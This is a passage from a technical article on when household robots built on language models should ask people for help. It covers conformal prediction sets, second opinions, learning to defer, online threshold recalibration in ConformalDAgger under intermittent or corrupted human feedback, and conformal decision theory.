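For robots, removing "none of these" might raise the success rate by preventing people from rejecting good lists, but it also prevents them from halting the robot when every option is wrong. A household robot could omit the option when sorting socks but should keep it when using a microwave. Straitouri and colleagues also note that experts may need a way to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances.

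Forcing a person to choose from a list can also cause mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, for example if they want the plastic bowl and it isn't listed. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how to limit the average rate of such mistakes. Its method relies on assumptions about how list length affects people, and experiments can test one of them.

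*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that for many kinds of data, no conformal method can build the lists that make people most accurate. In simulations, an algorithm that built lists specifically for human accuracy did better. A designer who uses it gives up the usual coverage guarantee and would need a joint test to get a success bound. The same test is useful after any search for the best threshold, because even that threshold may give a success rate below the target.

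### Asking for a second opinion

Another way to reduce wrong answers is to ask two people. Suppose each is wrong 5% of the time on a question with two options, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%), and they disagree in 9.5%. Whether the second opinion raises the success rate depends on how the robot handles disagreements. The table uses an ε of 15% and an h of 67%.

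| Who answers | Wrong answers accepted | Requests left unresolved | Success bound | Answers needed per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One helper | 5% | 0% | 81.7% | 1 |
| Two helpers, and the robot gives up if they disagree | 0.25% | 9.5% | 78.5% | 2 |
| Two helpers, and a third decides if they disagree | 0.7% | 0% | 84.5% | 2.1 |

A robot that gives up when two helpers disagree is safer than a robot with one helper, but succeeds less often. Asking a third helper recovers almost all of the lost success, but only if the helpers' errors are independent.

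Misleading questions break that independence. Suppose 4% of questions are worded so badly that everyone picks the wrong bowl, and each helper independently errs on about 1% of the rest. Each helper is still wrong about 5% of the time, but both are wrong in 4% of cases, 16 times as often as before, and they disagree in only 2%. Their frequent agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and a third helper would also get the badly worded questions wrong.

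*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) derives a lower bound on accuracy when several people choose from a conformal list, but it assumes that their answers are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends estimating the dependence between AI agents' answers when combining them. For human helpers, a designer could audit two together and count how often both are wrong on the same request. If that never happens in 60 audited requests, the upper limit on the rate is 4.9%, the same as for a single helper who made no errors in the audit. Confirming the 0.25% would take a much larger audit.

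Using a language model for the second opinion doesn't ensure independence either. In the block-moving example from Samani and Atkeson, GPT-4 checked plans that GPT-4 had written and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Several models can also agree on a wrong answer, as AI agents did unanimously on some exam questions in *From Debate to Decision* (2026). With a 95% coverage target, the conformal list still held more than one option in 81.9% of these cases, so the question would have gone to a person. A robot should therefore not skip its question just because several models agree.

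Getting a second opinion on every request also doubles each helper's load if the number of helpers per robot stays the same. In the earlier queue example with two requests per robot per hour, the mean wait for an answer would rise from 15 to 60 seconds, and the share of waits over a minute would rise from 9% to 34%. The robot also has to wait for the slower of the two helpers.

Asking the same person to confirm their choice is easier to arrange. Asking "I'll microwave the metal bowl, is that right?" could catch a slip of the finger or a misheard word. It won't help if the person believes the metal bowl is safe, and people who approve requests out of habit may approve this one too. Confirming only dangerous actions adds fewer questions and would still cover most of the wrong answers in the invented example based on AmbiK.

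### Checking the answer against the world

A robot can sometimes check a factual answer itself. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Yield*, using a text-based household simulation where a simulated person corrects the robot, sometimes wrongly. The robot can accept the correction, reject it, ask about it or go and look, and it chooses the option with the lowest expected loss.

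In one example, the person says a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The robot gives this a 50% chance of being true, so accepting and rejecting it both have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking has a cost of 0.25 and looking has a cost of 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the person's correction.

Looking every time gave perfect accuracy, because the simulation always lists everything in an open cabinet. When the method also used knowledge of where objects usually are, it looked less often. This version judged 98.7% of the corrections properly in the final test of 308 scenarios and completed every task. Cheng and colleagues did not test the method with real people, cameras or a physical robot, and their rule doesn't guarantee a success rate. The method also can't check preferences, because nothing in the cabinet shows which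 mug someone wants.

### Learning when to ask, and whom

Learning-to-defer methods train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person, and they can account for that person's weaknesses. If a helper is worse than the model at recognizing microwave-safe plates, the system can learn to answer those questions itself, whereas KnowNo does not account for who is answering.

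With several helpers, the system can also choose which one to ask. Suppose one person is wrong about 1% of bowls and 10% of mugs, and another is wrong about 10% of bowls and 1% of mugs. If bowls and mugs come up equally often, either person alone has an η of 5.5%, but sending bowl questions to the first person and mug questions to the second lowers η to 1%.

Training such a system usually requires many cases that every helper has answered, and retraining when the helpers change. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) avoids this training by using the conformal list. Its method picks the expert who is best at telling apart the options on the list. In image-labelling experiments, it needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert while maintaining accuracy when data was scarce. A household with two or three helpers could label enough cases for this method more easily than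 for full training, but the method still needs some record of what each person gets wrong.

Some work on deferral does not account for human mistakes. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), in which language models pass difficult questions to a human expert, assumes that the expert answers instantly and perfectly.

The cost rule from Pathak and Krishna does allow for wrong answers. When a question costs as much as one retry, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 82% of the time. At six retries the cutoff falls to 24%, and at ten the robot should never ask. The language models they tested, when left to decide for themselves, asked roughly as often even when questions cost four times as much. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence.

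These methods aim for high average accuracy or low average cost, and neither guarantees a minimum success rate. If the best policy succeeds in 80% of tasks, a system that learns it perfectly still misses an 85% target. The system may also act alone where KnowNo would have asked, so KnowNo's coverage guarantee no longer limits its errors. To get a guarantee, the designer can fix the policy and the group of helpers, then test them together on new tasks. The guarantee no longer applies if one of the helpers leaves.

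## Can the robot recalibrate from the answers it receives?

A threshold computed before deployment goes out of date when the person changes their mind or someone new takes over. Online conformal prediction keeps adjusting the threshold during use. The robot loosens the threshold if its list of options left out the correct one, and tightens it slightly if the list included it.

Most online methods need the correct answer at every step, which a robot doesn't get if it sometimes acts alone. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) adapt these methods to occasional feedback. Their update, intermittent quantile tracking, is the core of a robot-learning system called ConformalDAgger. They designed the system to detect expert shift, a change over time in what the human wants or does that makes old labels outdated.

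### How the threshold moves

After step t, the robot sets

q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ/p)(err − α) · obs

- q is the threshold on the nonconformity score.
- err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.
- α is the target share of misses, like ε in KnowNo.
- γ is a step size that the designer chooses.
- p is the probability of getting feedback at this step.
- obs is 1 if feedback arrives and 0 if it doesn't, in which case q stays the same.

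Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and p is 0.1, so γ/p is 0.5. An observed miss raises q by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and an observed hit lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Starting from 0.40, a miss followed by a hit takes q to 0.85 and then to 0.80. The model score an option needs to pass falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so the lists get much longer. One miss offsets nine hits, so q stops drifting when one observed step in ten is a miss.

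Dividing each adjustment by p, the probability of feedback at a given step, makes up for the steps without feedback. If feedback arrives at one step in ten and each adjustment is ten times as large, the threshold moves as far on average as it would with feedback at every step.

Dividing by p matters most when p varies. Suppose half of the steps are hard, with an 18% miss rate and feedback 80% of the time. The other half are easy, with a 2% miss rate and feedback 20% of the time. The true miss rate is 10%, which matches the target. But hard steps make up 80% of the observed ones, so the observed miss rate is 14.8%. Without the division, the robot would lengthen its lists unnecessarily. Dividing by p gives each observed easy step four times the weight of a hard one, which brings the average back to 10%.

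### What the guarantee covers

The long-run average miss rate approaches α for any sequence of situations and correct answers. The cases don't have to be exchangeable, so the person can change their mind as often as they like. If γ and p are constant and scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the average miss rate and α after T steps is at most

(1/γ + 1/p) / T

With the values above, this is 30/T, so after 100 steps the miss rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Getting within one percentage point takes 3,000 steps, about 300 of them with feedback.

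The proof shows this only on average over which steps get feedback, although the proposition reads as if it held in every run. In a run of 40 steps with p at 10%, there is a 1.5% chance that no feedback arrives. The threshold then never moves, and all 40 lists could miss. That miss rate would be 90 percentage points above the target, whereas the formula allows 75. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, accordingly describe such guarantees as being about expected coverage. Their method can also use prior knowledge about the scores, which could help a robot that has already worked in similar homes.

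Long-run coverage does not guarantee anything about a single task. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) describes a known way to cheat by listing every option nine times out of ten and no options the tenth time. This gives 90% coverage without using any information about the task. The guarantee also applies to steps rather than tasks, so a 100-step task could include ten misses and still meet the 90% target.

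Short deployments have little protection either. The guarantee is about the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments end. ConformalDAgger also resets its threshold at the start of each deployment round, so the count of steps restarts from zero.

Coverage doesn't guarantee success in ConformalDAgger either. The method predicts a movement instead of choosing from a list of options, so it produces a range around its prediction, and coverage means that the expert's movement falls inside that range. The robot asks for help when the range gets too wide. Otherwise it carries out its own prediction, which can differ from what the expert would have done even when the range contains the expert's movement.

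### What happens when the expert changes

Zhao and colleagues first tested the update on stock prices and electricity data, hiding the true values at random. The table shows coverage, against a 90% target, for a simple forecasting model with the smallest step size they tried.

| Steps with feedback | Amazon shares, without dividing by p | Amazon shares, dividing by p | Google shares, without dividing by p | Google shares, dividing by p |
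|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0% | 87.6% | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 86.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 89.5% | 89.7% |

On the electricity data, dividing by p raised coverage from 80.9% to 89.7% with feedback at 10% of steps, but made almost no difference with feedback at 50%. Because p was constant in each test, dividing by it had the same effect as choosing a larger step size. A larger step size can also widen the ranges. For Amazon's share price, with the largest step size and 10% feedback, dividing by p raised coverage from 90% to 94% but made the ranges nine times as wide.

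The next test used a simulated robot that carries a cup to a goal. A simulated expert corrected the robot at 20% of steps without being asked, and the robot retrained on the corrections after each round. In round five, the expert switched to a new goal. The share of steps with expert feedback rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an older method.

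EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the robot's control policy and decides when to ask for help partly by how much they disagree. Copies trained on the old goal can all agree and still be wrong about the new one. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate reached 100% when the goal changed and later settled at about 40%. ConformalDAgger's peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, which is about 80% coverage, short of the 90% that Zhao and colleagues aimed for in their other experiments. A third method, LazyDAgger, asked for even more help than ConformalDAgger.

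The methods performed similarly when the expert's goal stayed the same and when the robot started from an unfamiliar position. ConformalDAgger's advantage is therefore mainly in detecting that the expert has changed.

In the final experiment, a real robot arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A person first guided it through 50 straight wipes with a hand controller, then switched to zigzag strokes. With ConformalDAgger, the robot made few requests while the person kept to straight strokes, but its requests during zigzag strokes added up to about 35 time steps of human control. Requests from EnsembleDAgger and the similar SafeDAgger rose only slightly. LazyDAgger made as many requests as ConformalDAgger in only some runs, so it collected less data on the new strokes. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced a more distinct zigzag than EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, though this comparison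 was by eye.

### If people ignore the robot

ConformalDAgger assumes that the person always responds to a request, so p is 1 whenever the robot asks. If the true p is lower than the assumed one by the same factor at every step, the threshold adapts more slowly, but the long-run miss rate still approaches α.

Missing answers do more harm when people's response rate depends on whether the list was right. Suppose people respond to half of the requests where the list was right but only a quarter of those where it was wrong, perhaps because those questions are harder. With a 10% target, the threshold settles where 10% of the observed steps are misses, but the true miss rate is then 18%. A designer can record how often people respond to each kind of question and use those rates for p, but this doesn't correct for the dependence on whether the list was right, because nobody knows whether it was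 right for the unanswered requests.

A very low p causes problems even when the designer knows it exactly. With γ at 0.05 and p at 0.01, one observed miss raises q by 4.5, although scores only go up to 1. If q starts at 0.5, the robot then lists every option until it has observed nine hits, which takes about 900 steps.

### If the answer is wrong

The update treats the person's answer as the truth. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, studied what happens when some reports of hits and misses are false. A hit reported as a miss loosens the threshold and a miss reported as a hit tightens it, so the bias in coverage depends on the imbalance between the two errors.

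Random errors don't balance out, because hits are much more common than misses and most errors are therefore false misses. If each report is wrong with probability r, the threshold settles where

true miss rate = (α − r) / (1 − 2r)

With α at 10%, the true miss rate is 5.6% if r is 5%, and zero if r is 10%. If r is above 10%, the robot cannot bring the reported miss rate down to the target, so the threshold rises until every option is on the list and a robot like KnowNo asks about everything. In simulations with photographs in 100 categories, the lists likewise grew towards including all 100 labels.

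Random errors in the labels themselves have a similar effect. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* reports a test with 1,000 categories in which 15% of the labels were replaced at random. Coverage overshot its 90% target by 8.4 points and the lists averaged 171 labels. A correction that used the known error rate cut the average to 13 and almost eliminated the overshoot.

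A person choosing from a robot's list is more likely to err in the other direction. If the list contains the right bowl, the robot correctly records a hit even when the person picks the wrong one. But if the right bowl is missing and the person picks the closest alternative, as people often did in the labelling trials, the robot records a hit when it should record a miss. If this happens in half of all misses, and there are no other errors, a robot with a 10% target will have a true miss rate of 20%.

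Wang, Zecchin and Simeone propose two fixes. The first ignores impossible reports, such as a miss when the list contained every option. The second does this too, and also uses test rounds to estimate how often reports are wrong. With a 90% target, the list contains every option in nine out of ten test rounds and is empty in the rest, so the correct report is known in advance. With 50 test rounds and random errors, coverage stayed close to the target.

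These tests may be too easy for people. Someone who would settle for the closest of three wrong options can't make that mistake when the list contains every option or none. That person would then appear reliable in the tests, and the false hits would continue.

### If confident mistakes go unrecorded

A robot that gets feedback only when it asks for help gets none on its confident mistakes. Suppose it asks at 30% of steps, where its lists miss 10% of the time, and acts alone at the other 70%, where they miss 20% of the time. The observed miss rate is 10%, so the threshold doesn't change, but the rate over all steps is 17%. Dividing by p can't correct this, because p is zero whenever the robot acts alone.

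ConformalDAgger avoids the problem because the person also gives feedback at steps where the robot didn't ask. In the wiping experiment, the interface prompted the person at random 20% of the time. At home, people would be more likely to interrupt when they saw a mistake. If they gave feedback at steps where the robot didn't ask only when they saw a mistake, the robot would record misses at those steps but no hits, and its threshold would rise too far.

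Several recent methods deal with selective feedback. Ge and colleagues consider a system that always learns whether its list included the correct answer, but sees which answer was correct only if it did. Ignoring the misses would make the system look more accurate than it is, which would shorten the lists and cause more misses. Their method starts by listing every possible answer and only shortens the lists from there. When the correct answer isn't listed, the method uses the current threshold in place of that answer's unknown score.

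If the cases are independent draws from one source, this method has at least a 99.8% probability of keeping every list long enough for the target coverage over 1,000 steps. It is therefore a poor fit for expert shift. When the person changes their mind, the lists may need to grow again, which the method doesn't allow.

Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, drop the requirement of independent draws. They allow later cases to depend on the system's earlier choices, as would happen if people reacted to the robot. However, one term in their bound on the miss rate is defined using the difference between the actual and target miss rates, which is the quantity the bound is supposed to limit. The bound is useful only if that term shrinks over time, and their evidence that it does is experimental.

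The closest match to a robot that either acts or asks is in Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. Their system gets the correct answer when it asks and learns nothing when it doesn't. It chooses at random when to ask, so it also checks cases where the model is confident. Over T steps, it asks at a share T^(−1/3) of them, and expected coverage is at least

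β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where β is a level the designer chooses and M is the number of thresholds the system can use. With six thresholds and β at 90%, a run of 1,000 steps involves about 100 questions and guarantees only 53% coverage. A million steps would guarantee 86%, but a robot that makes 100 decisions a day would take 27 years to get there. The figures are somewhat pessimistic because the formula counts every question as a miss, and in experiments coverage stayed above the bound.

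Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to ask more cleverly can't improve the worst-case guarantee. A designer who wants this kind of guarantee therefore has to let the robot ask some questions even when it seems sure. The proof assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a robot whose actions change what happens next.

### If more questions tire the helper

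Recalibration needs the most feedback just after the person changes their mind. In the cup simulation, the share of steps with feedback tripled after such a change. Suppose a helper's corrections are wrong 5% of the time at the lower rate and, because of fatigue, 10% of the time at the higher one. Wrong corrections would then rise from one to six per 100 steps. ConformalDAgger also adds the corrections to its training data, so their effects can last beyond the current task.

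The update also can't distinguish a tired expert from one whose goal has changed. If a tired person wipes sloppily, their strokes stop matching the robot's predictions and count as misses. The range widens, the robot asks for more help, and the person gets more tired. Zhao and colleagues' simulated expert always gave the best action for its current goal, so the simulation can't show how strong this effect would be.

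Wang, Zecchin and Simeone's test rounds might detect a tired helper. In one version, the system runs a test at regular intervals and assumes that feedback stays either right or wrong until the next test. They simulated feedback that was wrong half the time, in long spells. Coverage stayed near the target with frequent tests but drifted too high with infrequent ones. Tired people are less predictable because they still get some answers right. The tests also add to their workload.

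After a run of misses, the robot could also ask a single question, such as "Do you want me to wipe differently from now on?" A "no" would suggest that the recent corrections were slips, and the robot could leave them out of its calibration and training data.

### Controlling failures directly

All of these methods control coverage, so the helper's mistakes still have to be subtracted separately. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, instead control a running loss, which can be any measure of how badly a decision turned out. After each decision, the robot updates a setting that makes it bolder when high and more cautious when low:

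new setting = old setting + step size × (target loss − observed loss)

Suppose the loss is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a success, and the target is 15%. Each failure then makes the robot more cautious, and each success makes it slightly less cautious. As when testing the robot and the helper together, the designer doesn't need to know h, η or ν.

The theorem requires a safe setting. If the robot stays at or below this setting for some number of decisions in a row, K, its average loss over them must be no higher than the target, whatever happens. If the robot starts at or above the safe setting, its average loss after t decisions (once t is at least K) exceeds the target by at most

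((starting setting − safe setting) / step size + K) / t

For example, if the starting setting is 1 above the safe one, the step size is 0.05 and K is 10, the excess is at most 30/t. After 300 tasks, the failure rate could still be 25% instead of 15%. Short deployments are also a practical concern. In a simulation with recorded pedestrians, the robot collided with people when the step size was too small for it to become cautious in time.

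The robot also has to observe the loss after every decision, so someone must report every failure, including those that happen when the robot didn't ask for help. If the helper is unreliable, there may be no safe setting, because even a robot that always asks can't do better than its helper.

If only wrong actions counted as losses, a safe setting would be easier to find, because in many situations the robot can stop instead of acting. But the guarantee would then limit harm rather than failure, so a robot could satisfy it without ever finishing a task.

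If the controller becomes more cautious by asking more often, it could also tire the helper, so that each failure makes the next one more likely.
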